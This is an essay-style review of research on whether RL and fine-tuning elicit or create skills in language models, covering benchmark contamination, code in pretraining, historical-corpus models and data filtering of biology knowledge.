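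Part of the gain from random rewards also came from undoing the harm of a bad prompt, which had lowered the starting score. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's team later reported that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text improved the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, nearly as much as random rewards had, without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several RL papers with official or standardised results and argue that such papers had underestimated their base models. Wu and colleagues likewise found that Qwen2.5-Math did much better without its chat template, and that much of the apparent gain from RL only brought the model back to that level.

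### Did Qwen remember the test?

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen's pre-training data included MATH-500, so they gave models the first part of each question and asked for the rest. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B supplied the missing words, "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?", and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B produced a different question.

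This table gives the share of questions that each model completed word for word from the first 60 per cent.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC (an American school competition) | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math also correctly answered 53.6 per cent of the shortened MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.0 per cent on LiveMathBench, which is newer than the model. Mathematical skill can't supply the missing half of a question, so these results are about as strong as evidence of contamination can be without access to the training data.

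To see whether random rewards also work on unseen problems, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic expressions with random numbers and trained Qwen2.5-Math on them. With 5 or 10 operations and fractions in most expressions, an exact answer was rare, so they gave partial credit:

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

Here a is the model's answer and b is the correct one (the published formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero). With this reward, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts it made before this training. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains at most, and rewarding bad answers made the model collapse. Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards had helped Qwen retrieve memorised answers to MATH-500.

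### Or did it write more code?

Shao and colleagues instead emphasise a habit that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had before any RL. It wrote Python code in 65 per cent of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. Its answers were right 60.9 per cent of the time with code and 28.0 per cent without. (A table in the paper gives 35.0 for answers without code, but only 28.0 fits the overall score of 49.4.) During RL with random rewards, the share of answers with code eventually rose to 95.6 per cent.

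The model may simply have used code on easier problems, so the researchers made it begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Its score rose by 15.0 points, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score fell from 36.8 to 15.2 per cent. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B also did worse when forced to use code. It had used code in most of its answers before RL, and nearly all its gains from RL came from problems on which it switched to ordinary language. So in both Qwen models, much of the improvement came from using the better of two methods the model already had.

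Code can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers withheld rewards from answers containing Python, rewarding the required format no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but rewarding wrong answers helped as much as before on MATH-500. They suggest that RL also reduced other unwanted behavior, such as repetition.

### Why the hidden corpus matters here

On new problems, a model that remembers answers should gain nothing from random rewards, while a model that solves problems better in code should still gain something. Random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the model, every reward except the one for correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. This favours the memory explanation, but each AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.

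Wu's arithmetic problems are new, but they don't test the coding habit well. Writing code can help a model set up a word problem, but an arithmetic expression is already set up. Qwen also has no way to run the code, so it has to calculate the same numbers whether or not it writes any. The coding habit might therefore not help on these problems even if it explained the whole gain on MATH-500.

Shao and colleagues report that Qwen still answered correctly after they changed the numbers in familiar problems, so it wasn't just repeating memorized answers. But it stopped writing code when they rewrote the same problems as different stories, so its use of code seems to depend on the wording of problems it had seen before.

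This suggests that memory and habit may have a common source. If Alibaba's corpus contained MATH problems with solutions in Python, the model could have learned the questions, the answers and the coding habit from the same pages. A researcher with access to the corpus could sort the 500 questions by whether they appeared with a Python solution, with an ordinary one or not at all, then compare the gains. Because the corpus is undisclosed, researchers can tell from the shortened questions that Qwen had seen much of the test, but not how many of the 21.4 points came from remembering it. *Exploration vs Exploitation* has the same difficulty. It argues that its training problems were new to Qwen2.5-Math because they don't appear among the sources Alibaba listed, but confirming this would require searching the corpus itself.

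Results from other models make a purely Qwen-specific explanation less likely. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that misleading or uninformative rewards also improved Llama on two kinds of logic puzzle. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compares two checkpoints of OLMo 2, one from the end of pre-training and one after another 5 billion tokens of mid-training. Both were trained on the same responses with the same random rewards, yet the results differed, so the cause was in the models themselves.

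The choice of training problems also matters. Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math with random rewards on 100 maths problems, and its scores rose. When they trained it on 10,000 varied chat prompts instead, its MATH score hardly improved and its AMC score fell. Training a fine-tuned OLMo 3 model with random rewards on 100 maths problems lowered its GSM8K score from 86 to about 32 per cent. Clay and colleagues think that narrow training strengthens whatever a model already tends to do, which helps only if that tendency usually produces right answers. The narrow set was also much smaller, so repeated training on the same problems may be part of the cause.

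*Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open, and the evidence above supports that. Random rewards are still useful as a control, as the later version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends. On MATH-500, rewarding correct answers raised the score by 29.1 points, only 7.7 more than random rewards did. Without this control, a researcher could have credited the whole gain to learning from correct answers.

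### Reasoning habits before RL

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues gave Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B the same RL on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 4, 7, 8 and 8 can make 24 as (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4. Qwen improved far more than Llama, and this difference doesn't depend on an old test.

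The researchers looked for four habits in the models' answers: checking a result, giving up on a failed approach, setting a smaller goal, and working backwards from the target. Qwen already showed these habits before RL, but Llama mostly didn't. For Countdown, checking and giving up on failed approaches mattered most, which makes sense in a game where most combinations miss the target.

They then trained Llama on text chosen to contain more of these habits and repeated the RL. This time, Llama improved about as much as Qwen. Examples with the right habits worked even when their final answers were wrong, so Llama can't have been copying correct solutions. This is much better evidence than the original comparison, because Qwen and Llama differ in many ways, while the two versions of Llama differed only in the added training.

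The experiment also shows how one could mistake creation for elicitation. Someone who tested only the second version of Llama would find the habits already present before RL and might credit them to Meta's pre-training. The same uncertainty applies to Qwen. Its habits may come from ordinary web pages, or Alibaba may have added worked solutions late in pre-training, and researchers can't tell which from the finished base model.

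### A few decisions in a long answer

If RL mostly brings out existing skills, a base model should need only a little help to match its RL-trained version. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues on Qwen3-4B-Base seems to confirm this. The RL-trained model chose about 4 per cent of the tokens and the base model chose the rest, which closed 90 per cent of the gap between the two models on AIME.

But those tokens had large effects, because each one became part of the text that the base model had to continue. The average answer grew from 3,248 to 6,217 tokens. The later replacements added more to the score than the opening word "Alright". When the researchers kept the opening but used the base model's most probable token where the two models differed, the base model solved 14.7 per cent of the problems, compared with 18.4 per cent with the RL model's tokens. So the gain didn't come only from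 making the base model less random.

Zhang and colleagues examined successful answers to 19 problems that the base model had failed 16 times in a row. About 75 per cent of the replacement tokens were ordinary changes of wording, and under 3 per cent were words that look like reasoning, such as "Wait". Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule cut the base model's score from 10.0 to 4.5 per cent. RL may teach a model to recognise when its reasoning has gone wrong, which would be a skill in itself even if the base model could already check its reasoning when prompted.

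The mixture of the two models also solved 67.5 per cent of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4 per cent for the RL-trained model and 61.6 per cent for the base model. Its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues caution that the result doesn't establish that RL created solutions the base model couldn't reach, since 256 attempts don't reveal everything a model can do.

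*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) argues more firmly for elicitation. It reports that RL changed the model's final output probabilities but left its internal representations of arithmetic reasoning errors largely unchanged. This fits the idea that RL helps a model use information it already has, but the finding concerns one kind of representation and may not hold for other skills.

### What a small fine-tuning set can prove

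Researchers often fine-tune a base model on a few hundred examples and, if it then succeeds, conclude that the model already had the skill. Whether that conclusion is justified depends on how much of the skill the model could have learned from those examples.

A single training example can contain the whole of a short fact or phrase, so fine-tuning can teach it directly. Qwen3-8B never wrote the film quotation in 10,000 attempts, but it did so 43 per cent of the time after fine-tuning on a mixture in which the quotation made up a fifth of the examples. The obvious explanation is that the model learned the quotation from those examples, not that fine-tuning revealed a hidden tendency to quote the film. Fine-tuning can teach answers to test questions in the same way, as well as any narrow rule that a model could copy from the examples.

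A broad skill is harder to learn from a few examples. If a model trains on 200 products of two-digit numbers and then gets most of the other 7,900 right, it can't have copied those answers. Either it worked out a general method from the 200 examples or it already had most of one. Shao and colleagues include an extreme case from earlier work, where RL on a single problem with its correct answer raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 26.0 points. One problem can't teach a model algebra, geometry and probability. But MATH-500 had leaked, and random rewards raised the score nearly as much, so the gain could have come from memory, code or a better response to the prompt.

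The number of examples can also mislead, because it matters who wrote them. Li and Liu point out that fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate its examples whatever their source, and that a stronger model's solutions can contain methods the base model would hardly ever use on its own. A thousand long solutions might repeat a few techniques thousands of times. LIMA's 1,000 responses came mostly from people writing about everyday subjects, so they were less likely to teach a new way of reasoning.

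A control whose training examples don't demonstrate the skill would help show whether the skill was already there. For multiplication, a researcher could fine-tune one copy of the base model on correct products and a second copy on the same questions with wrong products, then test both on new questions. If the second copy began to multiply correctly, the examples had taught it the format, and the method must have come from earlier training. If only the first copy succeeded, the result would be harder to interpret, because wrong examples may also teach a model to give wrong answers. Training the second copy on correctly answered additions in the same layout would avoid that problem, and such additions can also serve as a control in prompts.

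## Which skills disappear when their source material is left out?

Suppose a base model can multiply 47 by 36, and a researcher suspects it learned to do so from computer code. The researcher could test this by training a second model in exactly the same way but without the code. If the second model multiplies just as well, the first didn't need code to learn multiplication. If it fails, something in the code mattered, at least for a model of that size. This kind of experiment, called an ablation, requires pre-training at least two models, so most of the models used are small.

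### Keeping everything else the same

Several researchers have studied the effect of code by comparing existing models, which is much cheaper than training new ones. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, explain why such comparisons can't establish a cause. Models from different developers differ in many ways besides the amount of code in their training text, and the developers often don't disclose those differences. Two models from the same company can also differ in more than code. Meta made Code Llama by training Llama 2 further on code, so Code Llama has seen more text in total, and any improvement might come from the extra training rather than from the code. Such a pair also covers only two amounts of code, so it can't show whether a smaller amount would have worked as well.

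A controlled experiment has a subtler problem, which is what to put in place of the missing text. Petty and colleagues mixed web text with code from GitHub in different proportions and handled the problem in more than one way. These are the training sets for their comparison of no code with 50 per cent code, in billions of tokens:

| Training set | Web text | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 132 | 0 |
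| Code replaces half the text | 66 | 66 |
| Code added to the text | 132 | 132 |
| Extra text instead of code | 264 | 0 |

If code replaces text and the model gets worse at English, the cause may be the code or the missing 66 billion tokens of English. Adding code without removing text avoids this problem, but it doubles the length of training, which would probably improve the model regardless of what was added. The text-only model trained on 264 billion tokens controls for the longer training.

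Petty and colleagues trained five copies of each model from different random starting points. Without such repeats, a researcher could mistake a lucky run for an effect of the data.

### What code contributes besides programming

These models had 374 million parameters each, which is tiny by current standards. More code made them better at turning English sentences into a formal notation, including sentences with structures they had not seen while learning the task. When code replaced text, the line of best fit for scores on the simpler of two such tests rose by about 15 points between no code and all code. Petty and colleagues found that the share of answers with balanced brackets hardly changed, so better bracket-closing alone does not seem to explain the improvement.

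Training on code also improved arithmetic, especially with longer numbers. When code replaced text, scores peaked at 40 to 50 per cent code and then tended to fall. However, the questions were multiple choice, and some of the options were odd, such as "banana" and "house" for 68,824 × 42,716. A model could raise its score by learning to rule out words and numbers of the wrong size, without being able to calculate the product.

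More code in the training data lowered scores on general knowledge, on working out what a speaker implies, and on rewriting active sentences as passive ones. Scores on the passive task fell even when the amount of English stayed the same, so a shortage of English can't fully explain that drop.

Across all the multiple-choice tasks, training on code made results more varied and greatly improved some of them. Petty and colleagues conclude that it tends to help overall. But in the one set of tests they show in full, where code replaced text, the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

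At about the same time, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) at Cohere trained 64 models to study the same question. *To Code, or Not to Code?* reports most results as relative changes, so a rise of 3.4 per cent could mean going from 50 to 51.7. One experiment used six models with 470 million parameters, each trained on 200 billion tokens, with the share of code ranging from 0 to 100 per cent. Compared with the model trained without code, the one with 25 per cent code did 3.4 per cent better on reasoning in ordinary language and 3.4 per cent worse on world knowledge. Differences that small could be chance, since there was only one model for each mixture. The 31 per cent loss of world knowledge at 75 per cent code is much harder to attribute to chance.

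The order of training mattered too. A model trained on code first and then mostly on text scored 8.8 per cent higher on reasoning than a text-only model, although both were trained on 400 billion tokens. Some of what a model learns from code evidently carries over to text that has little to do with programming.

When code was left out of the training data, the average score on two sets of Python exercises fell to zero. This is unsurprising, but the test used a very small model and allowed only one attempt per problem. A larger model might do better with solved examples in the prompt and more attempts.

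### A model from before computers

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) tried this with a model that had almost certainly never seen code. They trained talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also trained a twin with the same architecture and amount of computing power. According to its model card, talkie-lm's *talkie-web-13b-base*, the twin's 260 billion tokens came from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages.

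Levine and colleagues tested whether talkie could learn programming from a prompt by giving it randomly chosen Python functions as examples, followed by a problem from HumanEval. They ran the same test on smaller models trained on the old text, and on matching models trained on web pages. Each model had 100 attempts per problem, and solved the problem if at least one program was correct. The models trained on old text did far worse than those trained on the web, although they improved slowly as they got larger.

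All their correct programs were either a single simple line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to a program in the prompt. In the example Levine and colleagues print, the prompt contains a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet. Talkie had to write the decoding function. It copied the encoding function and changed a plus sign to a minus sign.

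Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that talkie understands inverse functions. It might, but a model that copied the function and altered a character or two each time could also produce the minus sign by chance at least once in 100 attempts. Counting how many attempts made that change, and how many made useless changes, would help distinguish understanding from luck.

The twin's lead reflects more than the effect of code, because talkie's corpus lacks everything else people have written since 1930. Some of the lead may also come from contamination, because HumanEval has been public since 2021 and FineWeb contains pages from later years.

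### Why old text is a poor match for the web

Talkie performed about as well as its twin on basic language understanding and on tasks with numbers, so a model evidently doesn't need the web for those. It did worse on tests of knowledge, but the gap roughly halved when Levine and colleagues removed the many questions about things that didn't exist in 1930.

Talkie's developers suspect that scanning errors and a different range of subjects explain much of the remaining gap between talkie and its twin. There was no digital publishing in 1930, so software had to read all of talkie's corpus from scanned pages. In separate experiments, models trained on text from ordinary scanning software learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. Talkie and its twin used equal computing power,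 but a good part of talkie's may have gone to processing scanning errors. The old corpus may also have covered some of the tested subjects less well, which would lower talkie's scores even with perfect scans.

Some newer text also got into the corpus. Levine and colleagues used a classifier to remove documents whose wording seemed too modern, but an earlier 7-billion-parameter version of talkie had still learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The 13-billion-parameter model has learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues describe models of this kind as "contamination-free by construction", which is too strong if the corpus contains an unknown amount of post-war text. Even so, talkie couldn't have learned Python from a stray editor's introduction written in the 1950s, because Python first appeared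 in 1991.

### Teaching talkie to repair software

In *talkie-1930-coder*, the Hugging Face user ricdomolm later went beyond prompting and fine-tuned talkie on 100,000 transcripts of software repair. The fine-tuned model solved an average of 4.48 per cent of 446 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. This sounds remarkable for a model whose pre-training text predates electronic computers.

The web twin provides the necessary comparison. In *talkie-web-coder*, ricdomolm reports giving it the same fine-tuning and the same test.

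| Pre-training text | Tasks solved in each run, out of 446 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| English from before 1931 | 23, 18, 20, 23, 16 | 4.48% |
| Web pages | 31, 23, 23 | 5.75% |

The difference is less than six tasks and comes mainly from one of the twin's three runs. The other two were no better than talkie's best. With so few runs, and only one fine-tuned copy of each model, the difference could easily be due to chance.

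The transcripts may have taught both models nearly everything they used on this test, so what they had read before made little difference. Talkie could write only trivial programs from a prompt, so its score is probably evidence that it could learn to repair software through fine-tuning, rather than that it already had the ability.

The test may also have been too hard to show a difference. If neither model can solve more than a handful of tasks, the twin could be much better at programming and still score about the same. An easier programming test after fine-tuning would help to settle this, as would stopping fine-tuning at 1,000 and 10,000 transcripts to test both models. If the twin led at first and talkie caught up later, web text would have given the twin an early advantage that the final scores don't show.

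### Checking that a cutoff holds

An experiment of this kind depends on the excluded text being absent from the training data. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took particular care over this when they built TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters. They trained it for about two and a half passes over 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. They built a new tokenizer from the old text, since a modern one would have had tokens for modern words, and they filtered out library stamps, web addresses and other traces of digitisation.

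To see whether anything had leaked, they took 2,344 historical events from Wikipedia's timelines, running from 1700 to 2025. They measured how improbable TypewriterLM found the description of each event and its year:

bits per byte = total loss in nats / (ln 2 × length in bytes)

A 100-byte description whose tokens have a total loss of 69.3 nats scores 1 bit per byte. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens makes the figure comparable between models with different tokenizers. For TypewriterLM and talkie, bits per byte rose around the cutoff and stayed higher for descriptions of later events. For Llama 3.1, a modern model, the figure stayed flat.

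This is reassuring about the corpus as a whole, but a few leaked books can go unnoticed in an average over a decade. Luo and colleagues therefore also asked the models about 1,744 of the events. Strict marking required an answer to give the right year and add correct information beyond the question, while lenient marking required only correct information. TimeCapsuleLLM, in the last row, is a smaller model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875.

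| Model | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, lenient | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Talkie, instruction-tuned | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, base | 0.9% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, larger instruction set | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

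Low scores on events after the cutoff are weak evidence that the training data excludes later text if the model can't answer questions about earlier events either. Under strict marking, TimeCapsuleLLM answered no questions correctly from any period, so its score of zero after the cutoff doesn't show that its corpus is free of later text. The base version of TypewriterLM has much the same problem.

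After instruction tuning, Talkie answered a third of the questions about earlier events correctly, but its strict score for later events was 0.0 per cent. Its developers had already found knowledge of the Second World War in the model, so the questions evidently miss some leaks. The base version had answered only 2.9 per cent of the questions about earlier events correctly. Some of the tuning examples came from old encyclopedias and may have taught the model a few of the facts, but much of the rise probably came from learning to answer questions.

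Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, its knowledge of the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and of the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals that the library catalogue had dated by the year they began. A volume from the 1960s could therefore pass as a nineteenth-century publication. Someone without access to the corpus could have noticed the leaks but not explained them.

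Luo and colleagues also tested whether modern wording puts these models at a disadvantage. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. They removed questions about modern life and had Claude rewrite others in an older style, so that "baking cookies" might become baking biscuits at the hearth. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2 to 40.0 per cent, while the score of Qwen3-4B, a modern base model, fell from 66.2 to 54.0. Talkie's score hardly changed. The rewritten set was smaller, and its questions may have been easier or harder than the rest, but a difference in difficulty wouldn't explain why the first two scores moved in opposite directions. A gap between a model trained on old text and a modern one can therefore reflect the style of a test as well as the skill it is meant to measure.

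### Filtering out dangerous biology

Removing everything since 1913 or 1930 is a blunt way to learn what any one kind of text contributes. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed a much narrower range of text to test whether developers could publish a model's parameters without also giving people help with biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, including a final annealing stage of 50 billion tokens with more instructional and specialist text.

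The filter had two steps. Software first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list drawn from 24,453 biology papers. A small language model then classified the flagged documents by whether they were about the unwanted subjects. For the strong version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the second step and removed every flagged document, which came to 8.42 per cent of the main corpus and 9.36 per cent of the annealing text. The weak version treated the main corpus in the same way but used both steps on the annealing text, removing 4.96 per cent of it. The filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one, so differences between them can't be explained by less training.

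The researchers used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46 per cent, and they had trained their unfiltered model only until it reached about 50, so they made two revised versions of the test. One leaves out the questions that other models could guess from the options alone. For the other, they computed the probability of each answer separately to stop the model from comparing the options.

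When each answer was scored separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models treated with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations when it processes unwanted text. O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss on general tests outside biology, but these tests cover common sense, reading and school subjects, so they could miss damage to a rarer skill.

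### How well the knowledge stayed lost

O'Brien and colleagues also trained the models further on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the removed subjects. The models with circuit breaking soon recovered their scores on WMDP-Bio, but the filtered models did not. The articles couldn't have taught the biology, so the models with circuit breaking must have retained that knowledge.

The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training on the biology papers. The filtered models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times the training that models protected only by post-training could withstand. But the filter had removed far more text than that. If the removed documents were of average length, those from the main corpus alone came to about 42 billion tokens, although many of them were probably harmless. O'Brien and colleagues also point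 out that someone able to run 10,000 steps could easily run more, and that good training material might be harder to get than computing power.

Putting the information in the prompt was far easier. The researchers had Claude write 1,000 questions about biology papers that a non-expert could answer using the paper's summary. When they included the summary, the filtered models did well. The models lacked facts but could still read and use a passage about biology. A tester who gave only the questions would have underestimated what the models could do with a search engine.

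A test score that rises after a little training may reflect better guessing, even when the test's most obvious shortcuts have been removed. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude rewrite the biology papers with false information, hoping that fine-tuning on the false versions would make the filtered models even more ignorant. Instead, it often raised their scores. The models can't have learned the right answers from these papers unless some correct facts survived the rewriting. The researchers suspect that the papers made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

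Filtering may not work as well for other kinds of behaviour. In earlier experiments by other teams, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers than models trained with it. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can show without special knowledge. A method such as long multiplication would probably also be hard to filter out, because many kinds of document can teach it.

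## What happens when the corpus and the later training are both controlled?

Most research on RL starts from models whose training text is undisclosed, so nobody outside Alibaba can say where Qwen2.5-Math's tendency to write Python came from. A few groups have avoided this problem by pre-training their own models on text they chose and then applying RL, so they can compare a model's answers before and after RL with its pre-training text. This is expensive, and their models have at most 4 billion parameters.

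### Following an answer format through RL

Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, trained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mathematical documents and up to three sets of synthetic maths problems. Each set has its own way of writing solutions:

| Dataset | Problems with solutions | Model that wrote the solutions | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 12.3 million | GPT-3.5 | Python code |
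| OpenMathInstruct1 | 1.8 million | Mixtral 8x7B | Code in another style |
| OpenMathInstruct2 | 14 million | Llama 3.1 405B | Ordinary language |

The formats have distinctive tags and layouts, so software can identify which dataset an answer imitates. After pre-training, the researchers applied RL using the practice questions from GSM8K, the school maths test. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. In most runs they used PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO.

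One of the small models was trained on TinyGSM and on four passes through OpenMathInstruct1. Before RL, 62 per cent of its answers were in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28 per cent in the TinyGSM format. Within one pass through the RL questions, nearly all its answers were in the TinyGSM format, and its accuracy had risen.

A second model was trained on eight passes over OpenMathInstruct1. It started RL with a mix of formats similar to the first model's, and its TinyGSM-format answers were more accurate than its others, yet by the end it wrote almost all its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format. It got worse near the end of training and finished with lower accuracy than the first model.

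The first result is easy to explain. A model's score is its accuracy in each format, weighted by how often it uses that format. Suppose, to make up some numbers, that the first model got 10 per cent of its OpenMathInstruct1 answers right, 30 per cent of its TinyGSM answers and none of the rest:

0.62 × 10% + 0.28 × 30% ≈ 14.6%

The model would score 30 per cent if it switched entirely to the TinyGSM format, even without getting better at either kind of answer. RL pushes it towards that format because TinyGSM answers earn a reward more often. But the same reasoning predicts that the second model would also switch to TinyGSM, so rewards alone can't explain what it did. Zhao and colleagues treat that run as a failure of RL. In most of their experiments, the most accurate format became dominant.

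Model size also mattered. RL led a small model trained on all three datasets to write TinyGSM code. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the same mixture switched to ordinary language, although before RL this had been its rarest format and TinyGSM its most accurate. It also ended up more accurate than the small model. Zhao and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at solving problems in ordinary language, while small ones depend on simple code.

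These experiments are the clearest evidence that RL can amplify something a model learned in pre-training, because the researchers know which dataset each format came from. They also show how hard it is to predict what RL will amplify. Before RL, the first two models used the same formats in similar proportions, and the same format was more accurate in both. Someone who saw only those outputs could not have guessed that RL would shift them in opposite directions.

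Amplification can make a model's answers less varied. In the small model trained on all three datasets, pass@64 fell slightly towards the end of RL even though single-attempt accuracy had risen. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the base model, some answers in ordinary language survived, pass@64 held steady and single-attempt accuracy was about the same. The loss of variety therefore depends partly on how strong a penalty the researcher chooses.

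Switching formats does not explain all of the improvement, because a model trained only on TinyGSM had no other format to switch to and still improved. The 1-billion-parameter models also improved on MATH-500, which has harder problems than their RL training did. One rose from 33.4 to 43.6 per cent. Zhao and colleagues say that the models already trained on MATH-like problems gained most. The models trained on OpenMathInstruct2 fit this pattern, with gains of about 10 points. But a model trained on TinyGSM and four passes of OpenMathInstruct1 gained 4.0 points, slightly less than the 4.8 points gained by a model trained without any MATH-like problems.

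All three datasets were generated from the practice questions of existing tests, including GSM8K. The models had therefore already trained on worked solutions to questions much like those used in RL, so we should expect RL to have mostly amplified what they had learned. Testing whether RL can do more requires problems that the corpus does not cover.

### Problems just beyond the corpus

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) used a program that generates word problems with a chosen number of arithmetic operations. For example, if a zoo has 6 elephants and 2 more lions than elephants, finding the total takes two operations. The researchers pre-trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations, then trained them with RL on 200,000 problems from a chosen range of difficulty.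 An answer counted only if every step and the final number were correct, which largely rules out success by guessing.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised the score on single attempts but never raised pass@128. On longer problems, the result depended on which problems the researchers used for RL. Problems with 11 to 14 operations were just beyond the range in the corpus, and the base model could solve some of them given 128 attempts. RL on these problems raised pass@128 both at that length and at 15 to 20 operations, where the base model almost never succeeded. The largest gain was 42 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues report that such gains disappear when the RL problems are too easy or too hard, and they call the useful range the model's "edge of competence".

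They argue that this reconciles the two sides of the dispute about RL. In their view, base models catch up with their RL-trained versions on standard maths tests because pre-training covered that kind of problem well, and RL extends ability where coverage was limited. This is plausible, but most of the models that caught up were Qwen models, whose training data is undisclosed. There is direct evidence that Qwen had seen much of MATH-500, but for other tests good coverage is a guess.

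It is also debatable whether a 20-operation problem requires a new skill. In pre-training, the models had learned every operation and how to carry a result from one step to the next. RL let them do this on longer problems than they had seen in either stage of training. That is a real gain in ability, but it may be greater reliability at a familiar method, like that of someone who can add up ten numbers and learns to add up twenty without losing track.

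In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied how often a particular setting appeared in the pre-training data. The corpus contained problems of up to 20 operations in one setting, such as a zoo, but only two-operation problems in another, such as a school. They then used both settings equally in RL. RL did not teach the model to solve long problems in the second setting when that setting made up none or 0.1 per cent of the pre-training data, but it did at 1 per cent, even for problems with 20 operations.

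One per cent of this corpus is about 100 million tokens, and 0.1 per cent is about 10 million. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 0.1 per cent would be 10 billion. The experiment can't show whether the share or the number of tokens matters, so the 1 per cent threshold is weak evidence of how rare a subject could be in a commercial corpus before RL stopped working.

Zhang and colleagues also divided a fixed amount of compute between mid-training on problems with 11 to 14 operations and RL on the same range. Using a fifth of it for RL gave the best single-attempt score within that range. Using four fifths was better for problems with 15 to 20 operations, where combining the two stages beat RL alone by 10.8 points. The two stages can partly replace each other. If a developer releases a "base" model after mid-training, a tester might credit pre-training with a skill that came from mid-training,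 and find that later RL adds little.

### RL on partly trained models

Developers normally apply RL after pre-training has finished. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) applied it to checkpoints saved along the way. They pre-trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, 20 per cent of which came from high-quality maths data, and trained each checkpoint with GRPO, an RL method, on problems modelled on GSM8K. For comparison, they fine-tuned copies of the same checkpoints on one worked solution per problem, then applied RL to some of those copies.

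After only 4 billion tokens of pre-training, a fifth of what a common rule of thumb recommends for a model of this size, direct RL raised the GSM8K score from about 2 to about 18 per cent. From 10 billion tokens on, direct RL did about as well as fine-tuning followed by RL, although the model trained with direct RL had seen none of the worked solutions used for fine-tuning.

The 18 per cent is a best case, because some runs from checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens failed, depending on the random seed, and the researchers report the successful ones. In one failed run they show, the model learned to format its answers correctly but hardly got better at finding them. Its reward during training looked almost the same as in the successful run, so a researcher watching only the reward would have missed the difference. A single failed RL run on an early checkpoint is therefore weak evidence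 that the model could not have learned the skill.

Single-attempt accuracy can rise from 2 to 18 per cent without the model learning anything new. A model that solves every problem 2 per cent of the time will solve about 48 per cent of them at least once in 32 attempts (pass@32). Bansal and colleagues therefore also measured pass@32, and found that direct RL raised it too. When they applied RL after fine-tuning, single-attempt accuracy rose but pass@32 fell slightly. They conclude that direct RL expands the range of problems a model can solve, and that the narrowing other researchers have attributed to RL happens only when fine-tuning comes first.

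That conclusion goes a little too far. In the runs with fine-tuning, pass@32 had already risen substantially before RL began, which left less for RL to add. Whether RL "expands" or "sharpens" a model therefore depends partly on which training stage comes first. Thirty-two attempts is also a low limit. In the earlier pass@k study of finished base models, some caught up only after hundreds of attempts, so the early checkpoints might also have caught up with more attempts.

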